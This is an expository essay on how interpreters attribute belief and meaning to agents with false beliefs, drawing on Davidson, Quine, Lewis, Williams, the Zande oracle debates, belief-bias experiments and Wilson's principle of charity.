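# Interpreting an agent whose beliefs are false: charity and intelligibility

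## Why an interpreter must settle belief and meaning together

In philosophy of mind and language, interpretation means assigning beliefs, desires and meanings to an agent to explain what the agent says and does. Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, which are states directed at something that can be true or false, such as that it is raining. An interpreter has to infer these attitudes from speech, action and circumstances. False beliefs make this harder, because an odd remark may come from the agent's mistake about the world, a slip in the agent's reasoning, or the interpreter's misunderstanding of the words. The best-known response is the principle of charity. It holds, roughly, that an interpreter should find the agent largely right, or rational, or both, other things being equal.

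The American philosopher Donald Davidson, who did more than anyone to make charity central to the subject, illustrates the difficulty in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Two friends watch a ketch sail by, and one of them says "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but on the usual definition the smaller mast, towards the stern, stands behind the rudder on a yawl and ahead of it on a ketch. The speaker may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, and so have a false belief about the boat, or he may have seen the boat correctly and use "yawl" for what his companion calls a ketch, in which case his belief is true.

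Davidson thinks the second reading is more plausible if the speaker has good eyesight and a clear line of sight. The first becomes more plausible if the boat is half a mile off in haze. If the speaker called the last three ketches "ketches", he has probably misjudged this one. If he calls every boat with this rig a yawl, even in good light and close to the quay, he probably uses the word in his own way. The interpreter could also hand him binoculars and see whether he takes the remark back.

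If the speaker has good eyesight, he probably believes, correctly, that the boat is a ketch, so he probably uses "yawl" to mean ketch. His eyesight is therefore indirect evidence of what the word means, because it is evidence of what he believes.

### One observation, two unknowns

The listener's evidence is that his friend accepts a certain sentence. Davidson calls this attitude holding true, and he makes it the basic evidence for interpretation because an observer can detect it early. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that an interpreter may know that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing what truth the sentence expresses.

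A person holds a sentence true because of what it means to him and what he believes, and Davidson describes holding true as "the vector of two forces". On his account, a sentence's meaning is largely its truth condition, or what would have to be the case for it to be true. In the listener's English, "That is a yawl" is true if and only if the boat is a yawl, but in the speaker's English it may be true if and only if the boat is a ketch. If the listener knows the truth condition, she can infer the speaker's belief from his acceptance of the sentence, and if she knows his belief, she can infer the truth condition. If she knows neither, his acceptance is compatible with any number of meanings, as long as she attributes a suitable belief to him in each case. Davidson's *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974) concludes that a theory based on which sentences a speaker holds true must interpret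 his words and specify some of his beliefs simultaneously.

That paper also draws an analogy with decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, and a simple case shows why the analogy is good. Suppose a woman carries an umbrella whenever her credence in rain (her degree of belief, from 0 to 1), multiplied by how much she dislikes getting wet, exceeds the nuisance of carrying it, which we set at 1. She takes it if her credence is 0.5 and her dislike is 3, but also if her credence is 0.1 and her dislike is 15, since the product is 1.5 in both cases. An observer who sees her with the umbrella therefore cannot tell whether she expects rain or just hates getting wet. The observer can find out by offering her a choice between a prize if it rains and the same prize if a ball drawn from a bag is red, where one ball in four is red. She should bet on the rain if her credence is 0.5 and on the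 bag if it is 0.1. An observer can thus isolate her belief from a pattern of choices, though not from any single one, as long as she is fairly consistent from one choice to the next.

Beliefs and words come in connected groups. Suppose the friend on the quay goes on to say that yawls have feathers and nest in the cliffs. The listener would start to suspect that "yawl" is his friend's name for some seabird, rather than credit him with astonishing opinions about yachts. To believe that a passing object is a yawl, someone has to believe a good deal else about boats. If too many of those beliefs are missing, it is no longer clear that the belief is about a boat at all. Philosophers call this dependence of one belief's content on others holism. It gives the interpreter more to settle at once, but also more to check against. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes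 a theory of German on which "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. That statement is correct, since snow is white and grass is green, but the theory has difficulty accounting for speakers who point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee".

A false conclusion does not show that someone has reasoned badly. An argument is valid when its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false, so a valid argument can have false premises and a false conclusion. Suppose the friend reasons aloud that every yawl carries its jigger behind the rudder, that the boat is a yawl, and that the boat therefore carries its jigger behind the rudder. His argument is valid, but its conclusion is false because the boat is a ketch. If he has misjudged the boat, the mistake is in his second premise and not in his reasoning. Now suppose someone else argues that every ketch has two masts, that the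 boat has two masts, and that it is therefore a ketch. The premises and conclusion are all true, but the reasoning is bad because yawls also have two masts.

An interpreter can also use the fact that a valid argument stays valid when one noun consistently replaces another. If "ketch" replaces "yawl" throughout the friend's argument, the argument is still valid, although the first premise is now the false one. An interpreter who has picked out words such as "every" and "so" can therefore recognise the pattern of an inference before settling what the nouns mean. This is one reason Davidson's interpreter looks early for logical structure in what people say.

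The friend's argument is also evidence of what he believes about the boat. On either reading of "yawl", he concludes that this boat's jigger stands behind the rudder, which is false. Reinterpreting the word was attractive because it spared him an error about what he could see, but it no longer does. To spare him that error, the listener would also have to reinterpret "behind" or "rudder", and he seems to use those words in the ordinary way in many other sentences, so it seems much more likely that he has misjudged the boat.

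### Starting from nothing

Friends talking to each other never doubt what most of the words mean, so they easily miss how much interpretation takes for granted. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, Davidson's teacher, imagined a case without this shared vocabulary. A linguist must translate a wholly unknown language with no dictionary, bilingual helper or prior knowledge of what its speakers think. Quine called this task radical translation.

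The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes how a linguist begins to translate an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess, since that is what she would have said herself. Once she has worked out which local words signal yes and no, she can test the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in front of another rabbit, and then in front of an owl. If he says yes to the rabbit and no to the owl, she keeps the guess. For Quine, the only evidence is the speaker's dispositions to assent and dissent in observable circumstances, and the linguist uses it to produce a manual that pairs sentences of the speaker's language with sentences of her own. But even her first guess assumes that the speaker saw the rabbit and believed it was one.

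Davidson's version, radical interpretation, also starts from scratch with observable behaviour, but it aims for a theory that would let someone who knew it understand the speaker. A translation manual need not do this, because someone could have a perfectly accurate manual pairing Turkish sentences with Finnish ones and understand neither language. Davidson's theory must state the truth condition of every sentence in the language. It must derive all of these from a finite set of rules about words and how they combine, since people with finite minds understand sentences they have never encountered.

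The interpreter begins with single observations, such as that a speaker held "Gavagai!" true at noon on Saturday, when a rabbit was visible to him. From many of these she generalises that speakers of the language hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. She then uses this generalisation to support a claim about meaning, that "Gavagai!" is true when, and only when, a rabbit is visible to the speaker. Observation alone doesn't justify this step from what people hold true to what is true, because the same observations would fit a community that says "Gavagai!" to mean that a hare is present and regularly mistakes rabbits for hares. To take it, she has to assume that people are mostly right about the animals in front of them.

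Davidson's method relies on charity at this point. As a first approximation, the interpreter assigns each sentence a truth condition that, in her own opinion, obtains just when the speaker holds the sentence true. She does this as far as she can, but departs from it when simplicity, the speaker's upbringing or what she knows of explicable error gives her reason to. An error is explicable when the speaker's evidence, position or training makes the false belief understandable, as with the ketch in the haze.

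Davidson held that the problem is "domestic as well as foreign" (quoted in The New York Review of Books), because people who seem to share a language still face the question of how anyone can tell that it is the same one. The friends on the quay face this problem over a single noun.

### Finding out what someone believes, and what makes it so

David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks the reader to imagine knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl over his whole history, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what particles he is made of, and how the events in that history depend causally on one another. The task is to work out from these facts alone what Karl believes and desires, as we would express it and as he would, and what his sentences mean.

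Nobody could carry out such an exercise, and Lewis did not mean it as advice. He was not asking how anyone could discover what Karl believes. His question was "how do the facts determine these facts?", and the all-knowing interpreter is only a way of dramatising it. (Lewis later found one fault in the set-up. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, says that asking about Karl alone would be right only if Karl were a unique being.)

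The two questions come apart on the quay. A listener who cannot decide between the readings may simply need a better view, or another few minutes of conversation. That is a problem about finding out. But suppose he had every physical fact about his friend, including how the friend would answer any question anyone might put to him. It would still make sense to ask what it is about all those facts that makes him a man who believes the boat is a yawl. According to interpretationism, to have beliefs and desires is to be correctly interpretable as having them. If this is right, the rules that a good interpreter follows also say what having a belief consists in, and charity is part of what belief is. Someone who accepts charity only as a rule of thumb for finding out can allow that there might be a believer who breaks it completely. (Whether all the facts together would leave just one correct interpretation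 is another matter, and Quine thought they would not.)

Lewis also had doubts about settling belief and meaning together. Davidson's problem was to take the sentences that Karl believes and find both what they mean and what Karl thereby believes. Lewis regarded this as part of his own problem and doubted that it could be solved separately. An interpreter who wants to read Karl's beliefs off his utterances must first set aside the occasions when he is lying or keeping a secret, which already requires some view of what he wants. Lewis also complained that the method gives too little weight to the beliefs people show in what they do without speaking. He preferred to work out Karl's attitudes first, from the evidence Karl has had over his life and all of his behaviour, with speech counting as more behaviour, and then to work out what his sentences mean.

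Lewis's order seems right for some beliefs. If the friend on the quay sketches the boat and puts the jigger ahead of the rudder, he has shown what he believes about it without using the disputed word. But Davidson argues that fine distinctions between beliefs are impossible without speech that the interpreter understands. His example is the belief that perseverance keeps honor bright. It is hard to think of a sketch, or any other wordless act, that would distinguish this belief from the belief that perseverance earns praise. The evidence has to come from what the person says, and an interpreter cannot explain why an utterance was a sensible thing to do without some idea of what the speaker takes it to convey. Belief and meaning therefore depend on each other again, whichever the interpreter meant to start with. Lewis kept in reserve a method that fills in everything at once, and thought that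 having to fall back on it "would be no great defeat".

### Charity as a condition and charity as a courtesy

"Charity" has a more familiar use in advice about how to argue, where it means putting an opponent's case in its strongest form before answering it, and not attacking careless wording. This courtesy is usually sensible, but a debater can withhold it and still understand every word his opponent says.

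An interpreter cannot choose whether to be charitable in Davidson's sense. He says that charity is "not an option" because without it she has no workable theory of what the speaker means, and without such a theory she cannot even identify a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that assuming a speaker reasons logically is not an act of goodwill, because an interpreter who found no consistency in what he did and said would have nothing to interpret. Philosophers disagree about whether the principle of charity requires truth, agreement, rationality or something else, but every version is a claim about what it takes to understand someone.

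The two uses can even conflict. A courteous listener looks for the best thing a speaker could have meant, which may be better than anything he had in mind, while an interpreter looks for what he does think, mistakes included. Suppose the friend calls a distant ketch a yawl in poor light, though he has always used "yawl" as everyone else does. A polite companion might pretend to have heard "ketch". The interpreter should conclude that he mistook the ketch for a yawl, and she can do so only because she takes him to be right about nearly everything else in view, including that it is a boat.

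## How reasoning can be understood when its conclusion is false

The friend who mistook a ketch for a yawl reasoned well from what he thought he saw, so a listener who knows what he thought he saw can follow his reasoning to its false conclusion. Other mistakes are harder to follow. Knowing how someone arrived at a false belief helps a listener judge what else he probably believes and what would change his mind.

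Suppose a family visits a seaside town on a Monday. The mother believes that every museum in town closes on Mondays, so she concludes that the maritime museum is closed. In fact it opens every day. Her reasoning is valid, but its premise is false. The father has no belief about Monday closures, but he walks past the museum, sees dark windows and a locked front gate, and also concludes that it is closed. The windows are dark because of a power cut, and staff are letting visitors in at the side. His reasoning is inductive, meaning his evidence makes the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it, and it was reasonable to trust that evidence even though it misled him.

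The daughter knows that every museum the council runs is free and that the maritime museum is free, so she concludes that the council runs it. She is right, but only by luck, because a private museum could also be free. The teenage son hears that the museum is closed, which puts him in a bad mood, and by lunchtime he believes his friends find him dull.

An interpreter can follow the reasoning of the mother, the father and the daughter because each of them treats one thing as a reason to believe another. The daughter has the worst argument of the three, although she is the only one of them whose belief is true. The son's belief can also be explained, but he did not reach it by reasoning. One belief put him in a mood, and the mood produced another belief.

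### What makes a belief a conclusion

The German logician Gottlob Frege described inferring as making a judgement because one is aware of other truths that justify it. That definition is too strict to count either the mother or the daughter as inferring, because one of the mother's premises is false and the daughter's premises do not justify her conclusion.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian sets a weaker condition, which he calls the taking condition. A thinker who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. Much of his exchange with Crispin Wright and John Broome concerns this condition, as Hlobil explains in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*. The daughter meets it because she thinks that her premises support her conclusion, even though they don't. The son fails it because he never regards the museum's opening hours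 as a sign of what his friends think. A football supporter may see that the statistics favour his team and yet believe that it will win out of pure loyalty, as he does every year. He takes the statistics to support his belief, but he doesn't hold the belief for that reason, so he has not inferred it from them.

Treating this "taking" as another belief, which is the obvious answer, risks an infinite regress like the one in Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). In Carroll's dialogue, the Tortoise accepts both premises of a valid argument but declines to accept its conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The Tortoise agrees, adds this as a third premise, and still declines. Achilles now needs a fourth premise, that if the first three are true then so is the conclusion, and each new premise will require another.

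The mother could get stuck in the same way. If her taking is a belief that her two premises support her conclusion, and she also reasons from that belief, then she has three premises. By the taking condition, she must take all three to support the conclusion, which requires a fourth belief, and so on. She would never conclude that the museum is closed.

A related regress arises for anyone who thinks of inferring as following a rule. To follow a rule, a person has to recognise that it applies to the case in front of her, and if recognising this is itself an inference, she needs another rule for that. Boghossian thinks that appealing to processes below the level of conscious thought won't solve this problem for reasoning in which a person is, or could become, aware of why she moves from one belief to another. Wright (2012) agrees that it won't if an account of inference has to respect the taking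 condition, and he concludes that philosophers should give up the condition.

*Inference Without the Taking Condition* defends this solution. On its account, the mother can infer that the museum is closed without representing her premises as supporting anything. She may treat them as if they supported her conclusion, but only in the trivial sense that she infers it from them. This stops the regress and fits young children, who seem to draw conclusions long before they have any notion of support. But something else must then distinguish the mother from her son.

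Other philosophers keep the condition but deny that taking is an extra premise. According to *Inference without Regress*, the mother only needs to understand the propositions well enough to see that it is impossible for her premises to be true and her conclusion false. This account fits the mother rather well, but it fits the father and daughter less well. The father's evidence does not rule out that the museum is open, and in the daughter's case there is no such impossibility to recognise.

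*The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference* (2022) proposes that in drawing the conclusion, the mother represents her premises as supporting it and commits herself to that. Similarly, a person who says "I promise" commits herself in saying it. The regress arises only if the taking comes first and causes the inference, whereas on this account the taking happens in the inference itself. The proposal easily accounts for fallacies, because people can commit themselves to a connection that does not exist. But according to the taking condition, a thinker draws her conclusion because she takes her premises to support it, and that "because" is harder to understand as an explanation if the taking consists in drawing the conclusion.

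No reply has won general agreement. *Reasoning without regress* (2019) rejects both proposals that treat taking as a belief and proposals that treat it as some other attitude. An interpreter can still use a more modest lesson, whichever reply is right. Pavese argues from Carroll's regress that nobody could turn every presupposition of her reasoning into a premise, however much time and energy she had. An interpreter who writes out someone's premises and conclusion has therefore left out the step between them, and she can't put it in by adding a line.

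The interpreter has to look for the inferential step in what the person goes on to think and do. When the mother learns that some museums open on Mondays, she will probably stop being sure about this one. The test is not perfect. The son may also give up his belief when he learns that the museum is open, but only because the news cheers him up. A funny film would cheer him up just as well, and so might also end his belief, but it would not change his mother's.

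### The man who drinks petrol

People also act on false beliefs. The philosopher Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is petrol. The case comes from *Internal and external reasons* (1979), which Finlay (2009) counts among the most influential papers in ethics since its publication. Does the man have a reason to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it?

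Williams sees the appeal of both answers. It sounds very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink this stuff, and natural to say that he has none but thinks he does. But if he drinks it, his desire for gin and his belief that this is gin explain his action just as they would if the belief were true. Williams insists that the truth or falsity of a belief cannot change the form of the explanation, which might lead someone to conclude that the man has a reason after all.

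Williams resists the temptation because he thinks that statements about a person's reasons concern his rationality as well as the explanation of what he does. The person should be able to reach these statements himself by deliberating, and deliberation can expose a false belief. Williams therefore holds that a desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong to think that the action would serve it. Both conditions apply to the man in the example. He wants to drink what is in the bottle only because he thinks it is gin. His desire for gin involves no mistake, but drinking petrol will not satisfy it. Williams still says that the man, if he drinks, is "relative to his false belief, acting rationally".

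Philosophers who hold that reasons must be facts reach the same verdict more directly. For them, a reason to do something is a fact that counts in favour of doing it, and it is not a fact that the bottle contains gin. They can point out that after the first mouthful the man would surely say he thought he had a reason to drink it. A friend who noticed the smell in time would tell him that it is petrol, without weighing his belief against the danger as if the belief counted in favour of drinking. The fact that it is petrol gives him a reason to put the glass down even before he learns of it. Williams allows for unknown reasons of this kind, as long as the fact bears closely and immediately on what the person is doing.

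This view has more difficulty saying what the man's reason was when he drank. It can't have been that the bottle contained gin, since that is not a fact. Some philosophers would say his reason was the fact that he believed it did. But as he poured, he was thinking about the bottle, not about his own state of mind. The fact that he had believed it would be his reason if he later booked an eye test because he had mistaken petrol for gin. The alternative is to say that he drank for no reason, which puts his act in the same class as idly drumming his fingers, although he could have told anyone who asked exactly why he was doing it.

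It seems best to separate the question of whether the man has a reason to drink from the question of why he drinks. He has a reason only if drinking would get him something he wants, and it would not. Why he drinks depends on what he took to count in favour of drinking, namely that the glass held gin. Some philosophers will object that a genuine explanation can cite only truths. They can say instead that he drank because he believed the glass held gin, and that he treated its holding gin as a reason. On either wording, an interpreter needs to know how things looked to him, because if she knew only that he had no reason to drink, she would expect him not to.

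A reason cannot explain what a person does unless he recognises it. Williams makes this point with Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, whose family insists that there is a reason for him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argues that even if the family were right, the reason could not explain anything Owen did unless he believed in it. Philosophers dispute the larger argument that Williams builds on this, and Finlay thinks they have universally misunderstood it, but the petrol case does not depend on that argument.

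### The poison oracle

A man with one mistaken belief about a bottle is easy to understand, because the interpreter shares nearly all his other beliefs. The Azande of central Africa are a harder case for philosophers. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied them in the late 1920s and found that they explained misfortune by witchcraft, a power they believed some people carry inside them.

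The Azande used witchcraft to explain events alongside ordinary causes, not in place of them. In *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande*, Evans-Pritchard (1937) describes how they explained the collapse of an old granary on the people sitting in its shade. Every Zande knew that termites ate the supports. They also wanted to know why these particular people were under this particular granary when it fell, and they explained this by witchcraft. Such an explanation was not eerie to the Azande, who expected to come across witchcraft at any time of day. Evans-Pritchard says that its absence would have surprised them as much as its presence would surprise an English reader.

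The Azande consulted an oracle called *benge*, a poison that they gave to fowls, to find out who was bewitching them or whether a plan was safe. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* describes a photograph in which the operator sits on the ground, holds a fowl's beak and pours the liquid in, while the questioner sits nearby and questions the poison. The Azande did this away from their houses, often at the edge of cultivated land, for secrecy and to avoid pollution and witchcraft. The fowl's death or survival gave the answer. They could then check the answer by reversing the question for a second fowl, so that the opposite result would confirm the first.

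The oracle was sometimes wrong. The Azande agreed that its errors needed explaining, and they had several explanations. Someone might have gathered the wrong plant or broken a taboo, or a witch might have spoiled the poison. Evans-Pritchard remarks that the Azande explained the conflict between experience and one mystical notion by appealing to another. They never considered that the oracle might be worthless in general.

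The first part of this is no harder to follow than the mother's reasoning about museums. A man who believes that the poison reveals danger, and who sees the fowl die, sensibly stays at home. A single excuse for a failure is also intelligible, since a chemist whose test gives an absurd result will suspect a contaminated sample long before she doubts chemical theory. But the Azande had an excuse available for every failure, so no failure could count against the oracle. Lukes (1967), in *Some problems about rationality*, lists this as a form of irrationality distinct from falsehood and bad logic. He says that people hold a belief uncritically when they protect it from unwelcome evidence with further explanations. An interpreter can therefore make sense of every step even when the overall handling of evidence is poor.

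### Whose standards?

According to Overing's *Introduction*, Evans-Pritchard thought Zande beliefs about witchcraft and oracles were logical but mistaken. He had compared them with "objective reality" as science describes it. The philosopher Peter Winch objected in 1964 that an outsider was in no position to call them mistaken on that basis, because people draw the line between real and unreal within a language and a way of life, and the Azande draw it within theirs. He argued similarly that to be rational is to conform to norms, and that an interpreter has to find out what the norms are in the society she is studying and what its members count as conforming to them.

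Winch was also answering Alasdair MacIntyre, who had argued that to explain why people accept certain standards, we sometimes have to say first that the standards are rational. When we explain why astronomers came to accept that the earth moves, we mention early on that the evidence supports it. To explain why the Azande kept trusting their oracle, we have to look for something other than good evidence. In both cases we use our own view of what is evidence for what. MacIntyre concluded that we cannot explain social behaviour independently of our own norms of rationality.

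Lukes argues that some standards belong to a particular context and that an interpreter has to discover them. His example is the Nuer, a people of the upper Nile who told Evans-Pritchard that twins are birds. Evans-Pritchard explained that the Nuer associate both twins and birds with Spirit, and that the saying expresses a twin's special relation to God. An interpreter who didn't know this would take the saying literally and wrongly accuse the Nuer of contradicting themselves.

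Lukes holds that other standards, including truth and basic logic, apply everywhere. If the members of a society did not distinguish truth from falsity, an outsider could never agree with them about which object they were pointing at, and so could never learn their language. They must also understand that if a statement is true, its denial is not, or they could not infer anything or tell one another anything. Lukes credits the philosopher Martin Hollis with a further argument that a society could hardly survive without making successful predictions, and that it makes no sense to predict events unless there are events to predict. The Azande and their visitors therefore assume a shared, independent reality.

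Hollis turned this into a claim about the order in which interpretation must proceed. Before an anthropologist can report that the Azande believe in a poison that answers questions, she must be able to translate their words for fowls, dying and asking. Like Quine's linguist with the rabbit, she has to assume that they see what is in front of them and say so. She must also assume that their simplest inferences are valid, or she could not identify their word for "not". She starts from these shared beliefs, which are ordinary, true and rational, and uses them to interpret the strange ones. Hollis called the shared beliefs a bridgehead, after the ground an army secures before it advances.

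Hollis regarded the bridgehead as a requirement for translation, not as something fieldworkers had happened to find in every society so far. In his view, a fieldworker who failed to find one would have no translations, and so no strange beliefs to report. Lewis gives his interpreter a comparable starting point, since she assumes that Karl learns from evidence by roughly the same inductive method as we do. Hollis's argument leaves open exactly which beliefs belong to the bridgehead. It would be unwise to include beliefs about the causes of illness, for example, since people have disagreed about those even when they agreed about who was ill.

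Ernest Gellner, a philosopher and social anthropologist, pointed out a risk in Winch's approach in a passage that Lukes quotes. An anthropologist who always looks for a reading that makes a society's beliefs sensible will always find one. She may then think she has discovered that no society believes anything absurd, when her method guaranteed that result. She may also miss cases in which a belief's absurdity is useful to somebody. H. O. Mounce raises a similar worry in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1973). If a practice makes sense merely because it has a fundamental place in a society, nobody needs to examine what it involves, and every doubt about it is answered in advance.

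The oracle gives some reason to side with Lukes and Hollis. Winch is persuasive about sayings and rituals that nobody treats as forecasts, and he is right that an outsider can confuse these with forecasts. But a Zande who is told that a journey will be safe, and then breaks his leg on it, thinks that something went wrong with the oracle. He would not need to blame spoiled poison if the verdict had not been about his journey.

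### The clan that should all be witches

The most disputed example of Zande reasoning is the Azande's rejection of a conclusion that seemed to follow from their beliefs about witchcraft. They believed that a post-mortem could prove a man had been a witch if examiners found witchcraft substance in his intestines. They also believed that men inherit the substance through the male line. A Zande clan consists of people related through the male line, so it seemed obvious to Evans-Pritchard that one proven witch would make the whole clan witches. He reports that the Azande "see the sense of this argument but they do not accept its conclusions". He thought that they had no theoretical interest in the matter and that their practice did not force them to consider it, since they asked the oracle whether a man was bewitching them now, not whether he was a witch.

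The argument that one proven witch makes every man in his clan a witch needs a stronger premise than that every son of a witch is a witch. From that premise it follows that the proven witch's sons and grandsons are witches, but not that his brothers or cousins are. To conclude that they are too, the Azande would also have to believe that a man can get witchcraft only from his father. Then the proven witch's father must have been a witch, and so must each earlier father back to the founder of the clan, which would make every living man descended from the founder a witch. By the same reasoning, a single post-mortem that found no witchcraft would clear the whole clan. The argument therefore depends on what a Zande meant by saying that witchcraft is inherited, and an interpreter should be slow to assume the strongest reading and then criticize the Azande for its consequences.

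Winch thought that Evans-Pritchard had done something of this kind. In his view, Zande ideas of witchcraft were not a theory for understanding the world scientifically, so a European who pressed them into a contradiction had misunderstood them. Other writers accepted the contradiction and argued about what it showed. *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (2011) describes an apparent choice between saying that logic itself varies from one culture to another and saying that the Azande are irrational, neither of which is comfortable. The sociologist David Bloor used the Azande to illustrate the first option, that there are incompatible ways of reasoning logically and no standard above all cultures to decide between them. Timm Triplett, in *Azande Logic Versus Western Logic?* (1988), answered that a close look at the reasoning shows it to be "impeccably Aristotelian". Richard Jennings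 then defended the view that the Azande had a logic of their own.

According to *Zande Sorites* (2014), Evans-Pritchard's argument about the inheritance of witchcraft is a disguised sorites, an argument that reaches an absurd conclusion by many small, plausible steps. In the familiar example, taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so taking grains away one at a time should leave a heap right down to the last grain. Nearly everyone rejects this conclusion, but hardly anyone can say which step was wrong. Evans-Pritchard's argument, on the paper's reading, passes witchcraft from one relative to the next in the same way. The paper also notes that Frege gave up deep commitments when Bertrand Russell showed him an inconsistency in his system. Few people have given up anything because of the heap, yet nobody concludes that they use a different logic.

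The relatives of a proven witch could also protect themselves by saying that the dead man was a bastard, and so not a real member of the clan. This excuse is good evidence of how they reasoned, because it is useful only to people who see that they would be in trouble if he were a kinsman. They accepted that the conclusion followed from the premises, and avoided it by denying one of them. The Azande may have had an inconsistency in their beliefs that they never resolved, but that doesn't show that they had no objection to contradictions.

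### When an unbelievable conclusion makes an argument look bad

British students are also reluctant to accept conclusions that follow from what they have been asked to assume. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic four passages of about 80 words, each written like a newspaper item and containing two premises. The students had to say whether a given conclusion followed. The researchers told them to assume that everything in the passage was true, and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

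Each student saw four arguments, each of a different kind. In one version, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, since the cheap ones can't be, but few people believe this. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, though people believe it, because the premises allow that every addictive thing is an expensive cigarette. When the experimenters swapped "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout, the valid conclusion became believable and the invalid one unbelievable. They checked their own impressions by having 32 other people rate how believable the conclusions were.

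Evans and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, with the following percentages of students accepting each kind of conclusion.

| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 | 32 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, the students accepted a believable conclusion equally often whether or not it followed. Validity made a difference only when they found the conclusion hard to believe, and even then more than half of them rejected a valid argument. The effect was smaller in the later experiments but did not go away. In the second, neither having to explain themselves nor seeing a whole passage instead of just the premises made a significant difference. In the third, stronger instructions told them twice to answer "yes" if and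 only if the conclusion followed from the passage.

In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, in slightly different forms. Of the 16 who accepted the first, 9 accepted the second, and of the 16 who rejected the first, 8 accepted the second. A student's response to one argument barely predicted his response to the other, so the figures do not divide the students into logical people and prejudiced ones.

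Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe the two main explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. People may check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion, and accept anything they already believe without checking. Or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and rely on belief when the premises neither establish the conclusion nor rule it out. The materials may also have contributed. Evans and colleagues note that the believable conclusions scored near the top of the seven-point scale, while the unbelievable ones were on average only about a point below the middle, so belief may have influenced people more strongly to accept the first than to reject the second.

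In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues question the contrast between logic and belief, which they think is unnecessary in theories that extend logic to degrees of belief. Outside the laboratory, it is often sensible to let a conclusion count against an argument. Someone who is sure that all cigarettes are addictive can infer, from a valid argument that some are not, that one of its premises is false. The relatives of the proven witch reasoned this way when they called him a bastard. The students were told to treat every premise as true, so some of those who answered "no" may have been following a habit that is good in everyday life but wrong for the task. This habit can't explain why so many accepted invalid arguments for things they already believed.

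A speaker who says that a conclusion follows may only believe the conclusion, so his answer is poor evidence that he took his premises to support it. His explanation may help an interpreter tell the difference. Students who accepted valid but unbelievable conclusions tended to mention both premises, while those who rejected them tended to bring in irrelevant information. In the second experiment, six students accepted an argument that was both invalid and unbelievable, and all six mentioned both premises and nothing irrelevant. Evans and colleagues suggest that these students ignored their beliefs and reasoned poorly from the premises. But the experimenters also thought that some of the explanations were rationalisations of decisions the students had already made on other grounds.

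An interpreter who judges whether a stranger's argument is valid is doing what the students did and is probably open to the same bias. If the stranger argues validly for something she finds absurd, she may blame his logic instead of looking for a false premise. She can guard against this by replacing his nouns with letters, which removes the content she finds absurd, and then checking whether the conclusion still follows.

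## What charity asks: truth, agreement, rationality, humanity or knowledge

An interpreter can check a stranger's logic by replacing his nouns with letters, but to find out what he believes, she needs to know what the nouns mean. Philosophers who say she should assign these meanings charitably disagree about what she should aim for. She might try to maximize how much of what he says is true, how often he agrees with her, how well he reasons or how much he knows. Or she might try to attribute to him the thoughts she would have in his place. These aims usually lead to the same interpretation, so philosophers test them on unusual cases.

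### Making the most statements true

N. L. Wilson introduced and named the principle of charity in 1959 to answer a question about names. Suppose a man called Charles says that someone he calls "Caesar" conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the Latin ablative absolute construction, and was married to the British queen Boudica. An interpreter who understands all of Charles's other words wants to know whom he means by "Caesar".

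Wilson imagines an interpreter examining every individual in the universe. Julius Caesar makes Charles's first four statements true, and the king who married Boudica about a century later makes only the fifth true. Wilson's rule is to choose the individual who makes the largest number of Charles's statements true. "Caesar" therefore refers to Julius Caesar, and Charles has a false belief about Caesar's marriage.

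Wilson's rule counts only truths, so it ignores how Charles came by his beliefs. Siantonas (2023) points out that, as a boy, Charles could have memorised eight sentences about Caesar, half of them true and half false, and then by luck forgotten most of the false ones. Wilson would still give the same answer.

A speaker can also be wrong more often than right under Wilson's rule. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, imagines someone with fifteen beliefs about "Aristotle", seven of them true of a certain man and no more than six true of anyone else. The name then refers to that man, although eight of the beliefs are false of him. The interpretation that makes the most beliefs true can therefore still make most of them false, so Davidson's arguments that a believer must be mostly right don't directly support Wilson's rule.

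Jackman defends a broader version of the rule, which covers all of a speaker's words at once and includes beliefs the speaker has never expressed. These beliefs can't simply be counted, because anyone who believes that John has exactly three dogs is also committed to his having more than one, more than two, fewer than four, and so on without end. Jackman instead gives each belief a weight. One belief weighs more than another if the speaker would keep the first and give up the second on learning that one of them was false.

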